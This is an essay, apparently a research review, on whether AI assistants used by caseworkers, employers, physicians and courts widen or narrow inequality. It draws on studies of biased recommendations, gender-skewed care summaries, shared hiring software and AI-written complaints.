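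Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them showed the reverse of selective adherence. Severe bias in line with the stereotype shifted their choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against it shifted them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the familiar kind of bias is more obvious. They cite Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment on German and Turkish job candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. A participant may well suspect racism and discount the recommendations when an AI recommends only White men as construction managers, but may see nothing suspicious when it recommends only Black men.

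Participants in the two sets of experiments also faced different tasks. The Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction, and a stereotype could give them a reason to accept it anyway. The American participants had four similar résumés and no evidence against the advice. Stereotypes plausibly matter most in contested cases, where the professional has to decide whether to believe the file or the machine. Nobody has tested this directly, but many disability claims are contested in this way.

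There is little evidence from real employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bursell and Roumbanis of hiring at a large company, which found that people's judgments were more discriminatory when made with algorithmic recommendations than without them. The paper also cites work in which following an algorithm's recommendations brought in better or less conventional candidates.

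Selective adherence preserves existing inequality more than it creates new inequality. Reviewers held the stereotype before the software arrived, and in the Dutch experiments it affected their decisions just as much when the advice came from a human. Software could still make the bias worse by making the stereotype seem objective, but the comparison with expert advice shows no sign of this. For professionals, as opposed to the general public, these experiments show only a risk of selective adherence.

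### Two summaries of the same person

A summary that recommends nothing involves neither of those mechanisms, but it can disadvantage a woman less visibly, by describing her needs in weaker terms than it would use for a man in the same condition. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for this using real records from adult social care in London, starting with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs written between 2010 and 2020.

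Rickman used a language model to produce a second version of each description with only the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same dementia and the same flat. He did this because the women and men may have had different needs, so comparing their summaries directly would have proved little. He excluded texts that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and used software to check that the two versions matched sentence by sentence. That left 617 pairs.

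Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Two, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Any consistent difference between the male and female summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3's summaries for men and women showed no significant differences in tone, themes or individual words. Gemma's showed the most. They contained 15,065 words and phrases about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of about 5%. They also contained about 8% more terms about mental health for men. BART and T5 showed fewer and less consistent differences. For example, BART's summaries described care decisions as "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men.

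Gemma summarised the same notes differently when the person's gender was changed. Its summary for one man said that he had gone into hospital after a fall and been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary of the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma described another man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but described the matching woman as independent and able to look after herself "despite her limitations". It also began summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") instead of the person far more often for women than for men.

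Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men. He found only 18 cases in which any of the four models added a diagnosis that was missing from the notes, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. The disparity came mostly from Gemma leaving information out of the women's summaries.

By one measure of tone, Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than its summaries of men, which sounds like an advantage. In social care it is the opposite, because councils allocate help according to need, and a woman who seems to be coping will wait behind a man who doesn't. (The tone scores are shaky evidence in any case. The two programs that Rickman used to score tone agreed on the direction for Gemma, but across all the summaries their scores were almost unrelated.)

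A 5% difference in health terms is modest, and the examples are some of the clearest. A caseworker would see only one version, a bland summary, and would have no reason to think that a summary about a man would have been more alarming.

Earlier research had similar results. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review of studies on mostly older models, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. In one of them, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that more often emphasized assertiveness and achievement for men, and warmth and community for women. This count suggests that bias is common but doesn't measure how large it is, and it could overstate how common bias is if researchers who find none are less likely to publish.

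The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma matters more for an office choosing a product. Both came out in the same year and were of similar size, so this kind of bias is avoidable in language models. But a model that shows no bias on one task may still show it on another. Rickman cites a study in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias than other models when summarising Wikipedia articles. An office would have to test its own model on its own kind of file, and again whenever the supplier changed the model. Current models are much larger than the ones Rickman tested, and his results can't show whether they are more or less biased.

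Gemma introduced inequality into the summaries, since the two versions of each description were equal before the model rewrote them. The finding shows only a risk of unequal care, because Rickman did not measure any decisions about care, and the social worker who visits Mrs Smith can see for herself that she struggles with the stairs. He also did not ask social workers to summarise the same notes. If they would have played down women's needs just as much, Gemma would be preserving an existing gap in care.

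### One vendor, many employers

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but this is less likely to help if that firm uses the same software. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. One system's mistakes can then affect the same person at many institutions.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the first large set of real records on the problem. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company pymetrics screened these applications between December 2018 and December 2022, using online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The screening tool was a classifier, a program that sorts people into two groups, rather than a language model. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier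 to pick out applicants who played like a group of at least 50 employees already in the job.

A tool that looks for people resembling the current staff can preserve inequality. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and the games included no questions about race. Across all applications, its tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. US regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Here the ratio was 90%, so the tools passed.

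It passed partly because pooling results across jobs can hide opposite errors. If two jobs each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants, a tool might recommend 70 Black and 50 White applicants for the first job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the second. The tool looks fair overall because it recommends 100 applicants from each group, but for the second job it recommends Black applicants at only 60% of the White rate.

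Bommasani and colleagues also tested positions individually. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 10.6% of the positions they could test fell below the standard for Black applicants and 5.3% did for Asian applicants. Because some of these positions were popular, they received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The additional applications from Black applicants are more than a quarter of those they sent to these positions.

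These figures show how a working system treated real people, so they are stronger evidence than any experiment with invented résumés. They do not show that the system made hiring less equal than before, since it may have preserved disparities that already existed. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, states that these tools "increase racial bias", but the study had no record of how the same employers chose applicants before they bought the tool. It also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. These gaps in the evidence don't excuse the disparities, which are enough to justify an investigation under US law.

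The study's other main finding is that the tool rejected some people for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The tool rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each result were independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would be rejected all four times. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried those results into every application during that period.

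Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. There, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. They take the contrast as a sign that shared software causes the extra rejections. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers had deliberately made their applicants equally appealing, which left no weak candidates for several companies to turn down. Real applicants differ, so even employers deciding independently would tend to reject some of the same people.

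The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was shut out of the whole market, but some would have had to apply very widely to find employers that would consider them.

Some philosophers doubt that being screened out everywhere is a distinct harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that passing a first screen does an applicant little or no good if she doesn't get the job, especially if she never hears about it. The number of jobs is the same whichever software employers use, so a place that one person loses goes to someone else. This argument is a fair reply to the idea that a human glance at a résumé is valuable in itself, but it is less convincing about long spells without work, which can drain savings, damage health and put off later employers. Ten rejections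 for one person may do more harm than one rejection each for ten people, even if the same number of jobs gets filled.

For language-model assistants, this risk is inferred by analogy. Many products run on a handful of underlying models, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that tools from different companies can reject the same people if they share such components. A benefits claimant is worse off than a job applicant in one respect, since there is usually only one office to apply to. She can appeal, but if the tribunal's staff summarise her file with the same model, their summary may also omit the physiotherapist's note.

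### A heavier penalty for women who use AI

Inequality can also grow among the professionals themselves. If colleagues judge women more harshly than men for using an assistant, women must either lose standing or work without one, and men who use assistants freely gain an advantage.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to assess the same piece of code, which another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed that AI had helped. According to LeadDev, the penalty was 6% for men and 13% for women. Reviewers rated the quality of the work the same for both, as Canadian HR Reporter's *'Competence penalty'* notes, so the larger penalty for women did not reflect a lower opinion of their code.

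Male reviewers who did not use AI themselves were the harshest, but accounts differ on how harsh they were. LeadDev reports that they rated women who used AI 26% less competent, while Tech Monitor reports that they judged these women 26% more harshly than men who used it. Tech Monitor's version would mean a much smaller penalty in absolute terms.

Fortune (2026) reports that a test by a researcher named Chatoo found something similar with identical résumés for "Emily" and "James". Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's and twice as likely to doubt her competence. Both sets of reviewers were told that AI had helped write the résumé, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the AI and how much Emily would have faced anyway.

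The penalty may depend on how normal AI use is. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code with labels that varied the author's stated seniority and use of AI. Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings of the author's competence, but a junior title lowered them. In the earlier experiment, almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

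That fits poorly with Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent users of AI still trusted other users less. Working in a profession where everybody uses AI may matter more than using it oneself. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was in a short message beside the code. The experiment kept the code author's gender ambiguous, so it can't show whether women are still penalized more in a workplace like Microsoft. It only makes that less likely, because it found no general penalty that gender could increase.

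Where the unequal penalty exists, it preserves an older inequality. Butler and colleagues cite a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, from long before AI labels, in which other programmers accepted women's contributions more often than men's when they could not see the author's gender, and less often when they could. A woman's use of AI gives people who already doubt women's competence another reason to doubt it.

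It is less clear whether the penalty then widens the gap. Dataconomy (2025) reports that among 28,698 engineers at a technology company that gave everyone the same AI tool, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had adopted it after a year. Fear of being judged is one possible reason, but the gap appeared in the first month, before many engineers could have learned from experience how colleagues would react. Differences in their teams or tasks might also explain it. Among adopters, women used the tool somewhat less than men, though gender accounted for very little of the variation.

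These reviewers all judged code or résumés, and the result may not hold for professionals who decide other people's cases. In the advertisement experiment by Reis, Choi and colleagues, the penalty for doctors who used AI did not clearly depend on the doctor's gender or race. A benefits office where few staff use the assistant is more like the workplaces where women were penalized more than men. If managers there required caseworkers to label every AI-assisted file, they would have good reason to check whether supervisors marked down women more than men.

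## The case that assistants narrow inequality

An office that gave up its assistant because of these risks would return to decisions made by people alone, which are also unequal. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review of AI in heart care, cites a US study of 808 women who qualified for cholesterol-lowering statins. No language model was involved, yet Black women had only about half the odds of reporting that they took one.

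On this view, assistants should be compared with how professionals treat people now. A model can give the same advice about two patients with the same symptoms, whoever they are. It can also bring a struggling caseworker's decisions closer to those of her best colleague. Above all, it can help the warehouse worker write his claim as clearly as a lawyer would have, which until recently required money or an educated friend. Even the résumé-screening experiment offers some hope, since reviewers who copy biased recommendations would presumably copy fair ones too.

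### Two patients with the same chest pain

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient describing chest discomfort after a walk (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). This trial is separate from the one on difficult diagnoses. Half the physicians saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they read advice that GPT-4 had written in advance or questioned the model themselves, and could then change their answer.

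| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Gap | 16 points | 15 points |

Accuracy rose by about 18 points for each patient, so the gap between them hardly changed. The gap favoured the Black patient, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias the other way. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that this kind of bias comes and goes. They conclude that AI can improve decisions "while maintaining equitable care", but that description fits poorly with a 15-point gap.

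Physicians who saw the White man cut their error rate by only about a third (from 53% to 35%), while those who saw the Black woman cut theirs by nearly half (from 37% to 20%). Identical advice should have narrowed the gap if physicians had used it equally well for both patients, because there were more errors about the White man to correct. With 25 physicians per video, the difference between the two reductions could easily be chance. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering may explain some of the improvement. The JudgeGPT trial likewise found no clear change in biased wording in rulings.

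A model's advice can also change over time. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. Two patients with the same symptoms could therefore get different advice because they fell ill a year apart.

### Weaker staff catch up

There is better evidence that assistants narrow gaps among staff. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland. Everyone first did a short task without AI to measure their starting skill. The researchers then randomly chose who would have a tool based on GPT-4o for the main task.

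Some of the employees answered questions about insurance companies' long financial reports. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave employees who had the tool an average quality score of 2.21, compared with 1.89 for those without it. This was a 17% improvement, though the gain was closer to 12% after the researchers adjusted for background and starting skill. Employees with the tool also reported taking 34% less time, finishing in 33 minutes instead of 50.

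Employees who scored in the lower half on the first task gained most. Their average score rose from 1.38 on that task to 2.12 on the main one, which they did with AI. That rise overstates the tool's effect, because the two tasks differed and people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. A fairer comparison is with lower-half employees who had no AI. Their average can be estimated at 1.73 from the no-AI group's overall average of 1.89 and its upper-half average of 2.05, assuming the two halves were the same size (2 × 1.89 − 2.05 = 1.73).

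| Starting skill | Main task without AI | Main task with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 2.05 | 2.28 | 0.23 |
| Lower half | about 1.73 | 2.12 | about 0.39 |

On this estimate, the tool roughly halved the gap between stronger and weaker staff, from 0.32 to 0.16. That is a substantial narrowing, even if AI caused only about half of the rise from 1.38 to 2.12.

It did not extend to every kind of work. Other employees analysed a large insurance dataset, and those with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those without it. On the reports, the tool helped most when the answer lay in one section and less when employees had to gather it from the whole document, as is unfortunately the case with the warehouse worker's 140-page file.

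### Why equal staff can still treat people unequally

Narrowing the gaps among staff does not necessarily narrow the gaps among the groups they serve. Suppose one caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims and another 30%, but neither treats claimants with poor English differently. If the office assigns files at random, claimants with good and poor English both face an average risk of 20%, so making the caseworkers more alike would not narrow any gap between the two groups.

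Suppose an assistant lowers both caseworkers' rate of wrongful refusals to 10%, but handles clumsy letters badly. Both caseworkers now wrongly refuse 15% of claimants with poor English and 5% of the rest, and the two groups are equally large. The assistant has closed the gap between caseworkers but opened a ten-point gap between the two groups of claimants. Claimants with poor English are still better off, since their risk has fallen from 20% to 15%. Whether this is progress depends on whether one cares more about the gap between claimants or about the risk to those with poor English.

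Helping weaker staff catch up with their colleagues narrows gaps among claimants if disadvantaged people tend to get the weaker staff. If the caseworker who wrongly refused 30% of claims worked in a poor district and her colleague in a rich one, bringing her error rate down to his would remove a 20-point gap between the districts. Fitzpatrick and colleagues measured only the staff, but an institution has to know who serves whom before it can claim that a tool which helps its weakest staff also helps its poorest clients.

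### Complaints that win relief

People can also use a model on their own behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, publishes people's complaints about banks and other financial companies, and the companies' responses. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed more than 1.1 million of these complaints, from March 2015 to March 2024. Detection software classed almost none as AI-written before ChatGPT's release and 9.8% by the end of that period.

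After ChatGPT's release, companies granted some form of relief, such as a payment, in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably not. People who use ChatGPT may differ from people who don't, so Shin and colleagues also used instrumental variables. They predicted AI use from the share of homes in a person's neighbourhood with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. If those two facts affect relief only through AI use, this method can estimate the AI's own effect. Neither fact reliably predicted relief before ChatGPT, which supports that assumption.

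By this method, using a model raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4.9 to 8.9. That range looks too narrow, because the neighbourhood facts only weakly predict whether a complaint is AI-written. The odds that a complaint is AI-written would be only about a third higher in a neighbourhood where everybody speaks another language at home than in one where nobody does.

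Experiments with 1,010 people support the direction of the effect more firmly. Participants read real complaints, either in their original wording or after ChatGPT had edited them without changing the facts, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. In the second and third experiments, the participants had worked in finance. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments, and by 0.17 when the two versions were equally long. Clearer writing evidently made participants more willing to offer compensation for the same grievance, so people who wrote badly had been losing out for reasons unrelated to what had happened to them.

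It is harder to establish who used AI to write complaints. Shin and colleagues found that early use was highest in neighbourhoods where more people spoke another language at home, but that the difference had evened out by 2024. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used a different detection method on complaints to the same regulator. For the third quarter of 2024, they attributed 19.9% of the text from less educated areas to models, compared with 17.4% from more educated areas. But the share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. These figures describe areas, not individuals, so the people using ChatGPT in a less educated area may be its graduates.

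Shin and colleagues go further and call language models an "equalizer". Their statistical model suggests that people who used AI would otherwise have been less likely than average to win relief. They add that the people who struggle most to make their case gain the most, but this doesn't follow, because they estimated one average gain for everybody. The people who need the most help may use AI more without benefiting more from it.

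At 2024 levels of use, the levelling effect was probably tiny. If using a model adds 6.9 percentage points to a person's chance of relief, the 2.5-point higher rate of use in less educated areas raises their average success rate by less than 0.2 points relative to other areas. By the same calculation, highly urban areas gain about half a point over the rest of the country. The gain to an individual who can't write a clear letter is much larger than the effect on any gap between groups.

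An institution could instead rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before anyone judges it, so that complainants wouldn't need a chatbot. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tried this on complaints from the same database, with models deciding the remedy. He first had models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. The models awarded money more often to complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status writers, but by at most half a percentage point.

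Rewriting every complaint in one style cut the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87% when GPT-4o-mini made the decisions, but it reversed two of the gaps for another model, Jev. It also did not fix a larger problem, which is that two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Rewriting can also introduce errors, such as a wrong injury date, that would hurt a claimant more than clumsy writing. Two other models checked a sample of rewrites and judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of them, respectively, had changed a fact that could affect the remedy.

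### Going to court without a lawyer

Courts are a harder test of whether assistants narrow inequality. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that people representing themselves, called "pro se" litigants, were involved in about 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, for two decades. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year, when they filed 41,490 cases, compared with an average of about 23,000 before ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 pro se filings for 2026 as of May.

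Nobody can prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But the circumstantial evidence is strong. The rise is concentrated in cases that depend on a well-organised account of events, such as consumer credit and civil rights disputes, and is nearly absent from patent cases. In random samples of complaints, some of them written by lawyers, detection software found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

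More people are getting into court, but their results look much the same. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| How the case ended | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed it | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Success rates have stayed stable while the number of cases has grown a lot, so more people without lawyers are succeeding. Settlements within 180 days also rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Many of those people presumably received something, though the records don't give the terms, and a settlement could be a year's wages or a token payment. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it is unclear whether people are really getting more access to justice,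 because so few of them win, but counting only wins leaves out these settlements.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints whose vocabulary and sentence patterns resembled AI writing with other complaints from the same period, in two large categories of case. Neither group used a court form. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. In the few cases that reached a clear judgment, the AI-like complaints did no better.

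This doesn't mean that AI made anyone's case worse. Flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the sample before (79.4%, compared with 70.2%), and some of them may have had weak claims that they would never have filed without help. The flag is also imperfect, since some complaints from before ChatGPT would have triggered it. Cohen-Sasson's distinction between access to drafting and access to justice is still useful. A bank can settle a complaint because the story is clear and the sum is small, but a federal judge has to dismiss even a well-written complaint if the law gives the plaintiff no claim, and the other side usually has a lawyer to argue this.

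### Who gets the help, and how good it is

Critics reply that the people who most need a model are less likely to use one or to get good answers from it. The court records give some support to this concern for people with low incomes. People who can't afford the filing fee can ask the court to waive it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Over the same period, average filings by all self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. If the waiver rates apply to all of those filings, the number of cases with a waiver rose by about 31%, while the number without one rose by about 72%.

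The evidence on gender is mixed. Female engineers at the technology company described earlier were slower than their male colleagues to adopt the AI tool. In court, judging by first names, women made up 19.7% of the plaintiffs with AI-flagged complaints and 15.0% of the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gender gap among engineers may therefore not hold for people who bring a complaint without a lawyer.

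Even if everyone used assistants equally, they might not get equal help. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that models of the time did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and worst for people with both disadvantages. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that the disadvantage for weaker English persists in 34 newer models released for anyone to run. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 5.

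The models did not copy spelling mistakes from requests into their replies, but they did mirror poor organisation, thin content and limited vocabulary. Improving one of these aspects of a request by one level on a four-level scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the worst level to the best on the most influential aspect would add about 0.4 points. Zhou and colleagues graded only the first reply, and users who can tell that they need a better one can ask for it.

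*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models' explanations for students in India and the United States. All four gave simpler explanations to students whose profiles showed a low income. Family income is a poor guide to which students are struggling, whom a simpler explanation may suit.

The warehouse worker may get a worse letter from ChatGPT than a fluent neighbour does, yet the two letters could still be closer in quality than the ones they would have written alone. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the replies with what people could have written for themselves, so we can't tell from their results whether a model widens or narrows the original gap.

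### When every letter is well written

A good letter may also lose its influence once everyone can send one. This has already happened in hiring. In April 2023, the website Freelancer.com gave some members a button that wrote a cover letter for any job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the change. As supporters would hope, the tool helped most the people whose letters had previously been poorly matched to the job.

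Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they soon gave letters less weight. The link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' records on the site instead, which, as Cui and colleagues point out, may favour established workers over newcomers. The tool was available only to members who paid at least $8.95 a month, but letters from people on the free plan lost value too.

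Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated the extreme case, a job market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This narrows the hiring gap between the two groups, but only because employers can no longer tell who would do the job well.

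Courts have a stronger reason for suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, who has seen better filings from people without lawyers. She also recalls a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited cases that did not exist. A judge who has had that experience may well be warier of the next polished filing from someone without a lawyer, even if its author checked every citation.

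The comparison with hiring is limited because only one applicant gets each job, whereas a benefits office can in principle grant every valid claim. If caseworkers learned to ignore elegant prose, good writers would lose an unfair advantage, but caseworkers would have to rely on evidence that is harder to produce, such as a specialist's report. A claimant who can pay for a private appointment would have a report within weeks, while the warehouse worker might still be on a waiting list when his claim was decided.

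## Whether summaries and drafts sway decisions without giving advice

Much of the help that professionals get from models, such as legal research for judges and chart summaries for physicians, doesn't recommend a decision. People who trust human review tend to picture a professional deciding whether to accept a recommendation, as the caseworkers in Los Angeles and the police officers in the Netherlands did. If a summary can change a decision without recommending one, a professional who is good at resisting bad advice may still lose some of her independence.

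### Two accurate summaries of one file

Suppose only six facts in the warehouse worker's 140 pages matter to the decision. The benefits office pays if his condition is likely to limit his work for a year or keeps coming back.

| Source in the file | Fact | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital letter | He has a bulging disc, and most patients improve within six months | Opens with it | Ends with it |
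| GP's notes | Pain has flared up every few weeks since March, and he now takes stronger painkillers | "Reports ongoing pain" | Gives it in full |
| Physiotherapist's note | He cannot sit for more than twenty minutes | Omits it | Opens with it |
| Physiotherapist's note | He can walk 400 metres | Includes it | Omits it |
| Attendance record | He went to nine of twelve physiotherapy sessions | "Missed three" | "Attended nine" |
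| Employer's letter | He turned down a desk job | Includes it | Includes it |

The first summary reads:

> The claimant has a bulging disc. Most patients with this condition improve within six months. He can walk 400 metres. He missed three physiotherapy sessions and turned down a desk job. He reports ongoing pain.

The second reads:

> The claimant cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. His pain has flared up every few weeks since March, and he now takes stronger painkillers. He attended nine physiotherapy sessions and turned down a desk job. He has a bulging disc, and most patients with this condition improve within six months.

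Every sentence in both summaries is true. A caseworker who reads only the first will probably refuse the claim, because six months is less than a year. If she reads only the second, she will probably grant it under the rule on conditions that come back, and in either case she will have applied the law correctly.

Most of the difference comes from omission. Without mention of the flare-ups, she has no reason to think of the rule on relapsing conditions. Without mention of his limit on sitting, he looks unwilling to work because he turned down a desk job, whereas the second summary makes that refusal look sensible. Order matters too, since she may anchor on the six-month prognosis if she reads it first. The difference in tone is smaller. "Reports ongoing pain" suggests that she has only his word for it, although his GP has been treating the pain for months. The summaries also differ in how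 they present his attendance, since "missed three" and "attended nine" describe the same twelve appointments with different emphasis.

If she checks the first summary against the file sentence by sentence, she will find no mistakes, but it still isn't neutral. The second summary isn't neutral either, because it leaves out how far he can walk. Whoever reduces 140 pages to one has to choose what to leave out.

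### How often models change the framing

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego had models summarise Amazon electronics reviews and news interviews. They found that the summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models, and gave too much weight to the beginning of the text in 10.12% of cases.

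According to an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change whenever the labels differed. Some of those changes may be labelling errors, especially where a text was on the border between two labels. To measure how much weight the summaries gave to the beginning of a text, the researchers split each text into thirds and compared the wording of the summary with each part. This measure is questionable because many reviewers put their verdict first, and a good summary of such a review would resemble its opening.

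Most of the changes were also small. In that earlier version, which reported a lower average of 21.86%, summaries turned positive reviews negative or negative reviews positive in only 1.6% to 4% of cases, depending on the model. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral.

The team then tested whether framing affects what people do. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as 32% more likely, but the gap is 32 percentage points, so people who read summaries were about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

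The result shows that a summary can change a choice without giving advice. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the researchers selected summaries for their extreme changes in framing. Randomly chosen summaries might not have made people more willing to buy, given how often models toned down praise in the earlier version. The researchers also tested shoppers, not officials, and nobody spent any money. A caseworker can check the file and has a rule to apply, while the shoppers had a few lines about a radio. On the other hand, the texts were at most a few thousand words long, and a model has to leave out far more of a 140-page file. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

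In a Live Science interview for *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, Alessa suggested that similar shifts in summaries of health records or school applicants' profiles could affect how people see a patient or a student. The experiment on London care records found such shifts in summaries of institutional files, with one model playing down women's needs.

### What reviewers notice is missing

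Omission is common in medical summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries that a model had written from patients' charts. Most comments were positive, but the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

Some offices may hope to have a second model check the first one's work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then asked models to score each version against the transcript. On a measure of how well the models told flawed copies from originals, where 0.5 is chance, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when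 one had been removed.

Fox and colleagues suggest that the model misses omissions because the note contains no text it can identify as the error. Rewording the prompt and taking repeated votes did not solve the problem. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

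People may be better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. This gives some support to relying on human review, although a physician checking a note of one consultation has much less to read than a caseworker with a long file.

What the model's summary replaces also matters. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians judged summaries of simulated primary-care records and rated the AI's higher than their colleagues' for avoiding important omissions. But only 40.5% agreed that an AI summary contained nothing superfluous, compared with 91.9% for those by clinicians. A longer summary leaves out less, but it also saves less time and can make the important facts harder to find.

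Links to the original documents may help with this. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which a model answered a fixed list of questions about each heart-failure patient and linked key details to the chart. Physicians who relied on these summaries often finished their reviews faster without losing accuracy. A fixed list makes some omissions easier to spot, because readers can see which questions are unanswered. In a benefits office, the list could ask how long the claimant can sit.

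### Writing with a slanted assistant

An assistant's draft can affect the person who would otherwise have written it, as well as the reader. A judge who struggles to write the reasons for a ruling sometimes discovers that the ruling is wrong. If an assistant supplies plausible reasons, she may not notice the error.

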